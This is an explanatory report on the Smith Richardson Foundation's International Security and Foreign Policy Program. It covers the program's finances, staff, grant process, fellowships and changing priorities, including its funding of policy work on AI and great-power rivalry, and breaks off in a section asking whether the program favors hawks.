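# The Smith Richardson Foundation's International Security and Foreign Policy Program and its work on emerging technology

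## The foundation and how its international security program is organized

The Smith Richardson Foundation is an American private foundation that funds public policy research. H. Smith Richardson, whose family company made Vicks VapoRub, and his wife, Grace Jones Richardson, set it up in 1935. It works mainly through two grant programs. One covers domestic policy, and the other, the International Security and Foreign Policy Program, pays scholars and think tanks to study US strategy, defense and foreign relations. The international program includes the foundation's work on artificial intelligence.

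In US tax law, a private foundation is a charity usually funded by one family or company rather than by public donations. It invests that money and makes grants from the returns. In exchange for its tax exemption, it must each year spend roughly 5 percent of the value of its investments on charitable purposes, pay a small tax on its investment income, and file a public return, Form 990-PF, listing its assets, its officers' pay and every grant it paid. Nobody outside the foundation has to approve the grants. Because it doesn't have to please voters or customers, it can fund a book that takes four years to write, but it can also keep supporting a mistaken idea for a long time.

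### Where the money came from

H. Smith Richardson's father, Lunsford Richardson, founded the drug business in a North Carolina town. The son became president when his father died in 1919 and led the company until he retired in 1957, according to NCpedia's *Smith Richardson Foundation*. Under him, the Vick Chemical Company grew into one of the world's leading makers of over-the-counter medicines. Procter & Gamble bought the company, by then called Richardson-Vicks, in 1985, when the foundation was fifty years old.

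In *Our Mission and History*, the Smith Richardson Foundation reprints part of its founder's reasons for creating it. Richardson firmly believed in the right to keep a fortune and pass it on, and he also thought that "the greater the material wealth of the citizen the greater are his obligations". He believed those obligations were to give time and thought to the problems of government.

The current mission statement still reflects that interest in government. The foundation aims to contribute to public debates, address serious policy problems facing the United States, and help keep the country's social, economic and governmental institutions healthy. It also wants to help develop policies "to compete internationally and to advance U.S. interests and values abroad". This makes American advantage an explicit aim of its grantmaking, including its grants on technology. A funder with a global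 or humanitarian mission might pay for some of the same studies, but for different reasons.

The foundation has a conservative history. R. Randolph Richardson, who became president in 1973, was especially interested in free-market and pro-democracy causes. Leslie Lenkowsky, its director of research in the early 1980s, said of its work, "We don't create ideas, we nurture them, a bit like fertilizer." For example, the foundation backed the writer Jude Wanniski's research on supply-side economics, and his publications went on to guide Ronald Reagan's economic policy, according to *Smith Richardson Foundation*, a critical profile by the watchdog site Militarist Monitor.

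The same profile calls the foundation a major financier of neoconservatism, the school that favors an assertive use of American power. But it also reports that the vast majority of the foundation's nearly $170 million in grants between 1996 and 2005 went to educational institutions and scholarly work. Yale and Harvard were the two largest recipients, at more than $7 million each, and the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, came fourth with just under $6 million. The centrist Brookings Institution also received support. A fair description of the foundation would probably mention both its conservatism and its mostly academic grantmaking.

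### Assets and yearly giving

The foundation had $557.9 million in assets at the end of 2024, according to ProPublica's *Smith Richardson Foundation Inc*, a page that collects the foundation's tax returns. It had $42.2 million in liabilities, leaving net assets of $515.8 million. More than half of the liabilities, $23.2 million, were grants the foundation had promised but not yet paid.

The foundation paid $22.9 million in grants in 2024. Its charitable disbursements totaled $29.5 million, but that figure includes $6.6 million in operating costs such as salaries and benefits. The breakdown comes from Siviq, a site that republishes the raw fields of the foundation's tax return.

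For the legal minimum, though, operating costs count too. The minimum for 2024 was $26.9 million, which is 5 percent of the foundation's $547.1 million in investment assets after small adjustments for tax and returned grants. The foundation spent $29.5 million, but the trustees chose to treat $2.65 million of the year's grants separately, as a distribution from the foundation's capital. That amount equals the contributions the foundation had received, because a private foundation that gives to another can count the gift toward its own minimum only if the recipient passes the money on without counting it as well. (The giver here was probably the H. Smith Richardson Charitable Trust in Greensboro, North Carolina, which made five grants totaling $2.7 million that year, according to Grantable's *H Smith Richardson Charitable Trust*.) Without the $2.65 million, the foundation's 2024 spending was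 within about $35,000 of the legal minimum.

| Year | Total assets ($ million) | Charitable disbursements ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 443.2 | 23.7 |
| 2015 | 485.8 | 27.8 |
| 2019 | 510.2 | 26.8 |
| 2020 | 546.9 | 27.3 |
| 2021 | 606.7 | 26.1 |
| 2022 | 517.8 | 31.6 |
| 2023 | 545.2 | 28.3 |
| 2024 | 557.9 | 29.5 |

The foundation's spending has been much steadier than the value of its investments. In 2022 its assets fell by almost $90 million, but it disbursed more than in any other year in the table. The figures are not adjusted for inflation, so the growth since 2011 is smaller than it looks.

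Philanthropy Roundtable's *Interview with Nadia Schadlow*, a conversation with a former program officer, puts the foundation's assets at $726 million, well above any figure in the table. The larger figure may include related trusts. The foundation owns about 66 percent of Moorings Capital, a company in which it and three other tax-exempt bodies pool their investments, and some of those bodies share trustees with it. The tax return is the safer source for the foundation's own assets.

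All these sums, including the $558 million and the $22.9 million, cover the whole foundation, domestic grants included, so they don't measure the size of the international program. Form 990-PF has no line for a single program, and the descriptions of individual grants often give little help in sorting them. For example, Grantable's *Smith Richardson Foundation Inc* lists separate payments of $270,000, $200,000 and $20,000 to the American Enterprise Institute, each described only as "general operating support". The institute works on both domestic and foreign policy, so it is unclear from these entries which program paid.

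### Trustees, governors and staff

The foundation's financial address is in Greensboro, and its program staff are in Westport, Connecticut. It has trustees and a separate group of governors.

The foundation's 2024 tax return lists eight trustees. Peter L. Richardson, a nephew of R. Randolph Richardson, is chairman, W. Winburne King III is vice chair and Arvid R. Nelson is secretary. The other five, Michael Blair, E. William Stetson III, John P. Richardson Jr., Nicolas L. Richardson and Tyler B. Richardson, each reported spending an average of one hour a week on foundation business. Stetson, Nicolas Richardson and Tyler Richardson sit on the grants committee. In that time the trustees can approve or refuse proposals but can hardly look for projects themselves, so the staff must do most of the choosing.

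The governors are harder to identify because the return doesn't list them. In 2015 they included Zbigniew Brzezinski, who had been President Carter's national security adviser, the former CIA director James Woolsey, the retired general Jack Keane, and the economists Martin Feldstein and Carmen Reinhart. Brzezinski and Feldstein have since died, so the list is out of date, but it shows that the foundation wanted former senior officials and well-known academics close to its work.

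Marin Strmecki, the most important figure for the program, oversees both international and domestic grantmaking as director of programs. Through 2023 he was also senior vice president, while Peter Richardson was both chairman and president. The foundation's 2024 tax return lists Strmecki as president, the top staff post.

Strmecki specializes in Afghanistan. He was the Pentagon's Afghanistan policy coordinator from 2003 to 2005 and advised Zalmay Khalilzad, the US ambassador to Afghanistan and then Iraq, from 2004 to 2007, according to a biographical note from St. Michael's in Vermont. He also served as policy counselor at the US Mission to the United Nations. RealClearWorld's *Afghan Geopolitical Psychiatry* (2009) identifies him as a member of the Defense Policy Board, a panel of outside advisers to the secretary of defense.

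Strmecki has publicly argued for particular policies while holding his foundation post. In February 2009, while the new Obama administration was reviewing its Afghan strategy, he testified to the Senate Armed Services Committee under his foundation title. Small Wars Journal's *26 Feb SASC Hearing on Afghanistan and Pakistan* (2009) reproduces the main points. He told the senators that lowering American goals would be a mistake, and he recommended more resources and a counterinsurgency strategy built around protecting the population. The testimony gives a fair idea of the outlook of the man who runs the foundation's programs, but he was speaking for himself, so it is not evidence of a foundation position.

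The program officers work under him. Each finds, develops and recommends grants in one field, and most applicants deal with a program officer rather than anyone else at the foundation. The 2024 return lists three senior program officers, Allan Song, Mark Steinmeyer and Christopher Griffin, without assigning them to programs. Song's and Griffin's backgrounds suggest that they work on the international side. Asan Institute's *Allan Song* (2012), a speaker's biography from a South Korean think tank, lists Song in the same post he holds now and describes the foundation's work entirely in terms of security and foreign policy research.

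Hertog Foundation's *Christopher J Griffin* describes a specialist in US policy toward Asia and the Pacific who worked for Senator Joseph Lieberman, first as military aide and then as legislative director. Before that, he was a research fellow at the American Enterprise Institute. From 2013 to 2017 he directed the Foreign Policy Initiative, a hawkish Washington group. The profile doesn't mention a post at Smith Richardson, so only his name and field identify him as the Griffin who worked there.

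In November 2003 the *Boston Globe* reported that the foundation had paid for cars for three of its executives, including a $63,000 Audi for Peter Richardson and a cheaper vehicle for Strmecki. Richard Blumenthal, then Connecticut's attorney general, opened an investigation into Smith Richardson and another foundation in the state. Militarist Monitor's account of the episode doesn't give the investigation's outcome. Richardson's salary was then $364,000 and Strmecki's was $225,000. In 2024 Richardson received $775,554 and Strmecki received $711,430, before benefits.

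### What the program is for

The Smith Richardson Foundation says on its home page that the program aims to help the "U.S. policy community" develop effective strategies for national security and foreign policy. It lists the underlying tasks as securing the United States, promoting American interests and values abroad, and strengthening international order.

In Washington, "policy community" refers to two groups. The first makes or prepares decisions, and consists of officials in the Pentagon, the State Department and the White House, along with the congressional staff who draft defense bills and organize hearings. The second supplies analysis from think tanks and universities. The program mainly funds the analysts, and hopes the officials and staff will read their work. For example, around 2000 the foundation sponsored a RAND Corporation study of scenarios in which the United States defended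 Taiwan against a Chinese attack. Such analysis was clearly useful to military planners, and the foundation had no staff to do it.

People move back and forth between the two groups, including the program's own staff. Strmecki went to the Pentagon, Griffin came from the Senate, and Nadia Schadlow left for the White House in 2017 after twenty years as a program officer. This gives the staff a good sense of what an official might find useful. It may also narrow their idea of which questions are worth asking, though biographies alone aren't enough to establish that.

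A funder of this kind matters for AI governance, meaning the laws, institutions and agreements that shape how people build and use AI, because many of the open questions are about states. They include whether a ban on selling advanced chips would slow a rival's military or mainly push the rival to make its own, how much of a decision to use force commanders will hand to software, and whether two governments that distrust each other could verify a limit on AI weapons. Strategists, historians and political scientists study such questions and need funding. The program covers this work under what it calls "disruptive technologies".

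The program's work differs from technical AI safety research, in which computer scientists try to make AI systems behave as their developers intend and to detect when they do not. A grant for a study of Chinese military AI does not directly make a model safer, though it may influence the policies under which governments buy and deploy one. That influence could run in either direction, because the program's objective allows for both a study concluding that the United States must build military AI faster and one concluding that an arms race would leave the country less secure.

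## What the program asks of research and how much it pays

A scholar applying for a grant first submits a concept paper, a short outline that helps the staff decide whether to ask for a full proposal. The foundation pays for research and writing on subjects it has already chosen as priorities, so a strong idea on another subject will probably fail at this stage. The program takes applications all year, except for its two fellowship competitions.

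### From concept paper to board vote

The concept paper comes with a one-page data sheet giving the amount requested, the start date and length of the grant, and the names of the investigators. Granted, a grant-search site that reproduces the foundation's current guidelines, lists what the paper itself must cover:

- **Issue:** the problem, why it matters for public policy, and what the project would add to existing research.
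- **Personnel:** a short biography of each principal investigator.
- **Activities:** the research plan, including how the researchers would collect and analyze their data.
- **Products:** the books, reports or articles that would come out of the grant.
- **Timeline:** tentative start and end dates.
- **Budget:** an estimate divided among costs such as salaries, fees for commissioned papers, travel and data collection.

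The guidelines set the limit at six pages in one place and five in another, so five is the safer length.

Mark Steinmeyer, the senior program officer for domestic policy, described the next steps to the American Economic Association after the COVID-19 pandemic began. The staff read every concept paper and try to answer within six weeks, though the written guidelines set no deadline. If they are interested, the program officer tells the applicant in detail how to present a full proposal. Three outside experts then review the proposal. One might know the subject well, another the research methods, and the third might assess it from a public policy perspective. The applicant responds to their comments in writing.

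The program officer and the director of programs decide whether to put the proposal before the board, which meets three times a year. Board members read the proposal, the reviews and the applicant's response, and make the final decision. If they say no, the staff try to give the applicant feedback. Occasionally the board turns a project down but asks the staff to help improve it, for example by adding research questions or finding more data.

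Requests for more than $50,000, or for multi-year support of any size, have to wait for a board meeting. The staff handle other requests as they arrive. For a researcher who wants to study a new export rule before Congress revises it, a small grant may be more useful than a large one that comes four months later.

Steinmeyer speaks for the domestic program, and only some of his answers clearly apply to the international one. Both programs have the same board. The Smith Richardson Foundation's *Annual Report 2009* gives the same three meetings and $50,000 threshold for the whole foundation. Steinmeyer also presented policy relevance as a test for all the foundation's proposals. He described the three reviewers as standard practice, so the international program probably uses them too.

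Steinmeyer said that most funded proposals come about through networking, and that he looks for new work at conferences, on mailing lists and on Twitter. The international officers may work differently. But according to the 2009 report, the foundation had to reject the "vast majority" of unsolicited requests, so a researcher whom the staff don't know probably has little chance in either program. Steinmeyer accepts emails from strangers asking about priorities, and an applicant to the international program could reasonably email its officers with the same question before applying.

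The foundation's rules allow anyone to send in a concept paper. GrantExec, a site that repackages tax data, misstates those rules when it says the foundation "only funds pre-selected organizations".

The foundation's 2009 list of exclusions rules out:

- deficit funding for established operations
- building or construction projects
- arts and humanities projects
- historic restoration
- research in the physical sciences
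- evaluations that direct service organizations, such as charities running clinics or shelters, conduct on themselves
- educational or other support to individuals

Granted's truncated copy of the current guidelines includes only the last two items, so the others may have changed. Some exclusions are narrower than they sound. The program pays for diplomatic and military history, for instance, if it has lessons for current policy. Although the foundation doesn't support individuals, it pays for their research, usually through a university or think tank.

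### What counts as policy relevance

The foundation considers research policy-relevant if it would inform a decision policymakers face. A project must also add to knowledge, but Steinmeyer said the foundation often declines well-designed studies because they have limited relevance to policy. He said one of the two mistakes he sees most often is that applicants explain what their work would add to the literature instead of "how it would inform policymaking".

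The international program uses a similar test for doctoral students. It prefers dissertations that could directly inform US policy debates to those mainly about abstract theory or arguments within a discipline, according to MIT Political Science's *PhD student Daniel Cebul receives World Politics and Statecraft Fellowship*. Theoretical projects can still win. Cebul's is about how ambiguous signals affect bargaining and escalation in international crises, a fairly theoretical subject but one that might matter a great deal to a president.

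Two invented proposals show how the test might work for AI. In the first, a computer scientist wants to develop a new method for identifying which parts of a neural network, the kind of mathematical model behind most current AI, produce a given behavior. The proposal would probably fail, even if the work were excellent and could eventually help governments check military software. The method's first users would be engineers, and no official is waiting for the result in order to make a decision. Computer science isn't strictly a physical science, so the exclusion might not apply, but the "issue" part of the concept paper would still be very hard to write.

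The same scientist could instead ask what evidence about a model's inner workings the Pentagon should demand before it buys a system that selects targets. The science would then help an official make a decision. The scientist would need to understand military purchasing, or find a coauthor who does, and would mainly produce advice on purchasing rules rather than a new method.

In the second invented proposal, a political scientist wants to find out whether US export controls on advanced chips slow China's development of military AI. This proposal passes easily because the answer would help officials decide whether to tighten, loosen or keep the controls. A finding that the controls had failed would be just as relevant.

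The export-control study would be weakest in its method, and failing to explain methods is the other common mistake on Steinmeyer's list. He wants enough detail for a reader to follow the basic approach and see that the work would take enough time to merit a grant, without too much technical language. The researcher would have to estimate what the Chinese military would have bought or built without the controls. Comparing purchasing records from before and after the rules took effect would help, but military records are incomplete, and Chinese buyers may have stockpiled chips or found other suppliers. Interviewing some experts in Washington wouldn't solve these problems. Steinmeyer also advises applicants to "be bold", because he sees a fair number of proposals for small advances on existing knowledge. If several think tanks had already published on the same controls, the proposal would need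 better data than theirs.

The relevance test makes sense for a foundation that wants to influence policy, and it keeps the program from paying for work that only specialists will read. But it favors questions that officials already recognize. A study of a danger that no agency has noticed has no obvious audience in government, even if it would be more valuable ten years later. Whether the program funds such a study depends largely on whether the program officer can see a decision coming before officials do.

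### How large the grants are

The foundation made 282 grants in 2024, according to Grantable. That year's $22.9 million works out to an average of about $81,000 per grant. In 2013 it reportedly paid $20.7 million in 411 grants, or about $50,000 each. The average rose mostly because the number of grants fell by almost a third, while the total rose by only about 11 percent. Inflation also accounts for much of the increase.

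ProPublica's summaries of the foundation's tax returns list charitable disbursements but not the number of grants, so they can be used to check the dollar totals but not the count of 411. Disbursements were $25.1 million in 2013. If grants made up $20.7 million of that, operating costs were $4.4 million, which is plausible for a foundation of this size.

Figures also differ among the sites that republish the returns. For 2024, Impala lists about 280 grants but about 510 grantees, which can both be right only if many grants had more than one recipient. GrantExec places RAND in Brooklyn and the University of Notre Dame in Rochester, New York. Its dates are also a year late. The assets it lists for 2023 are those on the 2022 return, and its grant totals fit the earlier years much better. The table corrects the dates.

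| Year | Grants | Total ($ million) | Average | Median | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 411 | 20.7 | $50,000 | not available | not available |
| 2020 | 299 | 22.5 | $75,000 | $25,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 2021 | 250 | 21.1 | $85,000 | $50,000 | $2,000,000 |
| 2022 | 302 | 26.4 | $87,000 | $50,000 | $404,355 |
| 2024 | 282 | 22.9 | $81,000 | not available | at least $400,000 |

The largest grant in 2022 went to Stanford University. The American Foreign Policy Council and the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, two Washington think tanks, received $400,000 each, and RAND received $388,089. The American Foreign Policy Council received another $400,000 in 2024. GrantExec's yearly summary doesn't list the recipients of the million-dollar grants in 2020 and 2021, which may not have been for research. In 2009 the foundation's largest grant, $700,000, went to a leadership training center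 in Greensboro.

These averages are a poor guide to what a research project gets, because the foundation also makes small gifts, some of only $500, that pull them down. For example, if 80 of the 282 grants in 2024 were gifts of $5,000 each, the other 202 would average about $111,000. The number of small gifts is unknown, but the medians of $25,000 and $50,000 suggest that there are many.

The 2009 annual report is much more useful, because it separates the programs and describes each grant. That year the international program made 84 main grants totaling $11.5 million. The median grant was $125,000, or about $183,000 in 2024 prices, and the largest was $400,000. If the program's summer workshops, junior faculty grants and doctoral fellowships are included, the count is 119, the total is $12.9 million and the median is $96,000.

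Some of the listed sums may be payments on older grants, since the list adds up to what the foundation paid that year, which was about $5 million more than it awarded in new grants. Even so, the main grants were clearly larger than the foundation-wide averages.

Eighteen of the 84 grants paid a single author to write a book. These grants ranged from $40,000 to $150,000, with a median of $75,000. The $300,000 grants mostly went to teams that commissioned papers, ran programs abroad or briefed officials. Only 15 of the main grants were for $50,000 or less, and together they made up less than 6 percent of the money. The rest went to projects large enough to need a board vote.

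The annual report, unlike the tax returns, allows an estimate of the program's size. The international program received about 62 percent of the $20.9 million that the foundation paid in grants in 2009. The same share of the 2024 total would be about $14 million, but this estimate is rough because the share may have changed a good deal in fifteen years. Granted lists the current range for the program's awards as $50,000 to $300,000, which fits most of the 2009 grants.

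### What the tax returns leave out

In the 2009 report, a project entry typically gives the title, the people doing the work, the question they will study and what they will publish. The recent tax data contain only the phrase "general operating support" in place of nearly all these details.

"General operating support" normally means that an organization may spend the money on whatever it needs, including rent and salaries. It is much more likely that the $404,355 the foundation gave Stanford paid for particular projects, and that whoever prepared the return used one description for everything. *General Operating Support*, a page on the grant-listing site Zeffy, treats the label as the name of a grant program with a median award of $49,967. An organization misled by this might ask for help with its running costs, and the foundation would probably turn it down.

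The label omits the project and the author as well as the program. In 2024, for example, the American Enterprise Institute received $60,000, the same amount as the foundation's book grants for younger scholars. The payment may have been one of those grants, or it may have been something else. A grant for a book on military AI would look the same as a grant for a book on school reform if both went to the same think tank.

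This matters most for questions such as how much the program spends on AI. Searching the returns for "artificial intelligence" would find almost nothing even if the program had paid for dozens of AI projects. One can instead look for authors who thank the foundation in their books and papers, or for grantees that announce their awards. Both methods miss projects that never led to a publication and authors who didn't mention their funder, so any count of the program's AI grants is a minimum. An acknowledgment also rarely gives the amount, and matching it to a payment on the return is guesswork when one institution receives five payments in a year.

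### The two fellowships

The program runs two annual competitions for people early in their careers. These competitions are much easier to document than the program's other grants because the foundation publishes their terms and universities advertise them.

The Strategy and Policy Fellows program pays scholars to write books about US foreign and defense policy, relations between states, or the history of diplomacy and war. In the 2026 round, which closed on June 22, the foundation offered at least three grants of $60,000, according to the University at Albany. Only books by a single author qualify. Junior and adjunct faculty, research associates and postdoctoral researchers can apply. There is no age limit, but people who earned their doctorates within the past seven years get priority. Applicants don't have to submit a concept paper first.

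The grant was already $60,000 in the 2017 competition, according to Small Wars Journal's *Smith Richardson Foundation Strategy and Policy Fellows Grant Competition* (2017). Before that, the foundation ran a very similar competition for junior faculty. Jessica Weeks, then an assistant professor of government, won one of its $60,000 grants for a book on how domestic politics shapes dictators' decisions about war, according to R&D World's *Government professor wins foundation award* (2010).

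The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' consumer price index rose about 44 percent between 2010 and 2024, from an average of 218.1 to 313.7. The grant is still $60,000, but in 2024 that sum bought only what about $41,700 had bought in 2010, so it covered almost a third less archival research, travel and time away from teaching. The foundation would have had to offer about $86,300 to match what $60,000 bought in 2010.

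The World Politics and Statecraft Fellowship, which the foundation started in 2008, supports doctoral research in much the same fields. It pays for fieldwork, archival research and language training. The foundation awards up to 20 fellowships a year. Applicants must be full-time doctoral students at a US university who have finished coursework and passed their qualifying exams, according to the University at Buffalo's *World Politics and Statecraft Fellowship*. The US university requirement seems to be newer than the fellowship, because students in London and Canberra were among the 25 winners in 2009.

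Buffalo's undated page lists the award as $7,500, the amount the foundation paid in 2009. Granted lists $10,000 for the competition that closed on October 6, 2026, so the higher figure is probably current. If so, the raise has made up for most, but not all, of the inflation, since $7,500 in 2009 was worth about $11,000 in 2024.

At these rates, three book grants and twenty doctoral grants would cost the foundation $380,000, less than 2 percent of what it gave away in 2024. The two fellowships may still have a large effect on who works in the field, because a doctoral student who learns Chinese or spends a year in military archives can use that training for decades.

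## Great-power competition and the change in stated priorities

The program publishes a short statement of what it wants to fund, which the foundation has rewritten at least twice since 2009. The current version begins with great-power competition, meaning rivalry among the strongest states, here chiefly the United States with China and Russia. An older version, which grant directories still carry, begins with turmoil in the Middle East. Great-power rivalry was already in the 2009 statement and already received a large share of the money, so comparing only the current and older versions would wrongly suggest that the program moved from the Middle East to China and Russia sometime in the past decade.

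### Three versions of the statement

Grantable's *Smith Richardson Foundation- International Security & Foreign Policy Grant* gives August 2025 as its last update but reproduces the older text. The foundation probably wrote that text around 2012, because it describes political turmoil across the Middle East as an event of the past year, warns that internal events in Syria could draw in neighboring states, and describes the United States as still trying to recover from the financial crisis. An applicant who trusted the directory's date would be writing for priorities more than ten years old.

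The current statement appears without a date in Granted AI's *International Security & Foreign Policy Program*. It includes the question of how to respond to an "emerging alignment of adversaries" (China, Russia, Iran and North Korea). Washington began to treat those four as a group mainly after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and turned to the others for weapons and supplies. The wording is therefore unlikely to predate 2022 and seems more likely to date from 2024 or later.

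| | 2009 | About 2012 | Current |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main dangers | Low-intensity wars, great-power and regional rivalries, economic crisis | Turmoil in the Middle East, tension in East Asia, the financial crisis | Great-power competition, the alignment of four adversaries |
| Technology | New technologies, cyber conflict | Cyber attacks | Disruptive technologies |
| Regions | Europe, the Middle East, and East, Central and South Asia | Mainly the Middle East and Asia | Europe, East Asia, the Middle East |
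| What the program wants | Forces for both near-peer rivals and irregular wars; better intelligence, public diplomacy and postwar reconstruction | Ways for the United States to keep its world role on a tight budget | New thinking on political, military and economic instruments of power |

The Smith Richardson Foundation was already interested in great-power competition before 2009, when it wrote that it "continues to support strategic thinking on great power politics". The larger change is that the current text no longer mentions terrorism, state building, or Central and South Asia, which were major American concerns during the war in Afghanistan.

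The foundation's request has also changed. Around 2012 it wanted to know how the United States could keep fulfilling its role with less money. It now wants ideas for reshaping the "instruments of power", the means a government has of influencing other states, such as alliances, armed forces, sanctions and trade rules. This leaves room for more radical proposals.

### What the 2009 grants paid for

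The 2009 annual report makes it possible to compare these words with the money. The program's 84 main grants that year divide roughly as follows:

| Main subject | Grants | Total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Middle East and political Islam | 16 | 2.13 |
| Russia, the Caucasus and Central Asia | 10 | 1.66 |
| China | 12 | 1.41 |
| Afghanistan and Pakistan | 10 | 1.40 |
| Korea | 3 | 0.57 |
| Cyber conflict | 2 | 0.31 |
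| Everything else | 31 | 4.00 |

Some grants could go in more than one row. For example, the table lists a US-China dialogue about instability in North Korea under Korea, but the general pattern is clear enough. While American troops were fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan, the program spent about 31 percent of this money on the Middle East, political Islam, Afghanistan and Pakistan, and about 27 percent on China, Russia and Russia's neighbors.

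Much of the work on China and Russia had little to do with military rivalry. Yale Law School received $200,000 to promote legal reform in China, and the Dui Hua Foundation received the same amount for talks with the Chinese government about political and religious prisoners. The American Enterprise Institute received $200,000 to look for ways the United States and Russia could cooperate on public health, partly in the hope of improving relations. Other projects were closer to today's priorities. The Carnegie Endowment compared Chinese and Japanese military power, and a scholar in San Diego wrote a book about China's innovation in military technology.

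Daniel Brumberg and Steven Heydemann of Georgetown University received $200,000 from the foundation to study whether authoritarian states were forming an informal coalition against the international order. They planned to look for evidence that these governments were coordinating their policies. The foundation awarded this grant more than a decade before it included a similar concern, an alignment of adversaries, in its current statement.

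The tax returns for the 2020s rarely give the subjects of grants, but some recipients are specialized enough to allow a good guess. The Project 2049 Institute, a Virginia think tank that works on security in Asia, received eight grants worth $1.1 million from the foundation between 2020 and 2024. That was more than three-quarters of the grant money that Grantable's *Project 2049 Institute* lists for it. Most of the foundation's money presumably paid for work on China and its neighbors.

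The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank that works on defense, China and Russia, received 13 grants worth $2.12 million over the same years, according to Grantable's *Center for a New American Security Inc*. *Foundation and Nonprofit*, an undated list from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, puts the foundation in the top group of foundation donors, those giving at least $250,000. These grants fit the current priorities but don't show whether the share for work on China and Russia has risen from 27 percent in 2009.

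### Nadia Schadlow and the 2017 strategy

Former program officer Nadia Schadlow became deputy national security adviser for strategy and led the drafting of the 2017 National Security Strategy, according to Hudson Institute's *Nadia Schadlow*. Presidents use these documents to set out the main dangers to the country and how the administration plans to deal with them. The 2017 strategy said that great-power competition had returned and named China and Russia as the main rivals.

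This is the best-known connection between the program and government policy. As a program officer, Schadlow had read proposals on these subjects and talked to the people who wrote them, so she must have known the research well when she arrived. That knowledge probably affected the draft.

It is much harder to show that the foundation's grants changed the strategy. Schadlow was writing for a president and a national security adviser with views of their own, and many people in the Pentagon were already worried about China and Russia. The foundation may also have taken the phrase "great power competition" from the government. The phrase appears only in the current version of the foundation's statement, while the 2009 version refers to "great power politics". Better evidence would be a passage in the strategy that drew on a study the foundation funded, or an official's account of changing a decision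 because of one.

In the interview with Philanthropy Roundtable, Schadlow said that officials depend on outside experts because they are too busy with crises to make long-term assessments. She suggested tracing ideas through books and the debates that follow them. Her examples were Soviet studies, nuclear deterrence, missile defense and counterinsurgency, but she did not include the 2017 strategy. She was describing her own former profession and is sympathetic to it, but her account is plausible.

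Defense Priorities' *Winning great power competition* noted that counterterrorism continued to absorb substantial resources and attention even after the government's official strategy set new priorities.

### Are the four adversaries aligning?

In its current statement, the foundation assumes that an alignment is emerging. In February 2025, two analysts gave a congressional advisory commission very different assessments of that alignment.

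Andrea Kendall-Taylor of CNAS, formerly a senior US intelligence officer for Russia, argues that cooperation among China, Russia, Iran and North Korea is deeper and more durable than most officials assume. Kendall-Taylor (2025), in *China's Role in the Axis of Autocracy*, calls the group an "axis of upheaval", a name she coined with her colleague Richard Fontaine. Her strongest evidence comes from the war in Ukraine. Iran supplied Russia with attack drones and then helped it make its own. North Korea sent 12,000 soldiers and more than 2.5 million rounds of ammunition, and by 2024 nearly a third of the ballistic missiles Russia launched were North Korean. China provided machine tools and more than half of Russia's imported computer chips and chip components.

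Russia has provided military technology in exchange for some of this. US officials said in 2024 that Russia had given China technology to make submarines quieter, which Kendall-Taylor considers a sign of how quickly the relationship is changing. Russian officials also confirmed that the two countries were consulting on military uses of AI. The partners help each other evade sanctions too. The share of Russia's imports invoiced in yuan rose from 3 percent in 2021 to 20 percent in 2022. Kendall-Taylor expects this cooperation to outlast the war because Russia is preparing for a long confrontation with the West and wants partners.

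Christopher Chivvis of the Carnegie Endowment accepts most of the facts about Ukraine but thinks the "axis" is exaggerated. In *Cooperation Between China, Iran, North Korea, and Russia* (2025), he points out that nearly all the cooperation is between pairs of countries. The four have no joint command, joint planning, or shared ideology. Russia's January 2025 treaty with Iran commits each side only to not helping a country that attacks the other. China's trade with Russia is about a fifth of its trade with Europe and the United States, so China would lose a lot from a complete break with the West.

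China's relationship with Iran shows how results can fall far short of announcements. In 2021 the two governments identified $400 billion in possible Chinese investments over 25 years. *Cooperation Between China, Iran, North Korea, and Russia* (Chivvis and Keating 2024) reports that Iran had received only $185 million by 2024. China also traded far more with Iran's Arab rivals. In 2022 its trade was $16 billion with Iran, $99 billion with the United Arab Emirates, and $87 billion with Saudi Arabia.

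The main disagreement is about what will happen when the war in Ukraine ends. Chivvis calls the war the main driver of the cooperation and expects the ties to weaken without it. But he also argues that the four came together because they feel threatened by the United States, and a ceasefire wouldn't change that. His forecast therefore depends on Washington improving its relations with at least one of them, preferably China. Kendall-Taylor's case that the ties will last has some support from before the full-scale invasion. CNAS's *Navigating the Deepening Russia-China Partnership* (2021) described growing military and technological cooperation between China and Russia.

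The two analysts recommend nearly opposite policies. Kendall-Taylor wants more pressure on Russia and stronger support for Ukraine. Chivvis wants a negotiated end to the war, narrow limits on technology exports to China, and reassurance about Taiwan. He worries that treating the four countries as a bloc will push them to become one. Both analysts agree on the worst case, in which China attacks Taiwan and the other three take advantage of the crisis.

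Events since then have given each of them some support. When Israel and the United States struck Iran in June 2025, Russia and China did little to help. Kendall-Taylor and Lokker (2025) argued in *The Axis of Upheaval* that Russia's partners had also hesitated in 2022, when nearly six months passed before public reports of Iranian drones arriving in Russia, and they expected Iran's partners to help it rebuild. After further US military action in Iran and Venezuela in 2026, the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA, 2026) concluded that the muted Russian and Chinese responses showed some of the limits of the partnership, at least in the short term. ASPI's *The Sino-Russian partnership* (2026), an Australian study, found that Russia and China had been unable to give their weakened partners meaningful support, but still described the group as a threat.

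On this evidence, Chivvis seems right that the four will not readily fight for one another. Kendall-Taylor also seems right that they will sell each other weapons and help each other evade sanctions, which can do serious harm even without an alliance. The link between China and Russia is by far the strongest. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which held the 2025 hearing, calls it the central pillar of an emerging authoritarian alignment.

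There is no public record of the foundation paying for either analyst's work on this subject. It was the second-largest donor in Grantable's records for CNAS, so it may have supported Kendall-Taylor's research indirectly. However, her 2025 report with Lokker credits the Korea Foundation and an office of US European Command. That office also funded *Limits to the No-Limits Partnership* (Hamilton and Stent, 2026), a study of where Russian leaders think their interests diverge from China's.

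The Smith Richardson program could do the same. "Alignment" is a weaker word than "alliance" or "axis", and a project testing how far the four cooperate would be relevant to policy. But the statement also describes the alignment as a threat to the United States, and applicants tend to write what they think a funder wants to hear. Chivvis and Keating warned that it would be dangerous for Washington to frame its strategy around this cooperation. The program would learn more if it made clear that it also welcomes proposals from people who agree with them.

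### Does the program favor hawks?

Militarist Monitor's charge that the foundation finances neoconservatism has some basis in the 2009 grants. The American Enterprise Institute received $720,000, more than any other organization in the main group, and the Hudson Institute, another conservative think tank, received about $475,000. The two received a little over 10 percent of the money. Hudson's grants included one for Douglas Feith, a senior Pentagon official at the start of the Iraq war, to plan a government campaign of ideas.

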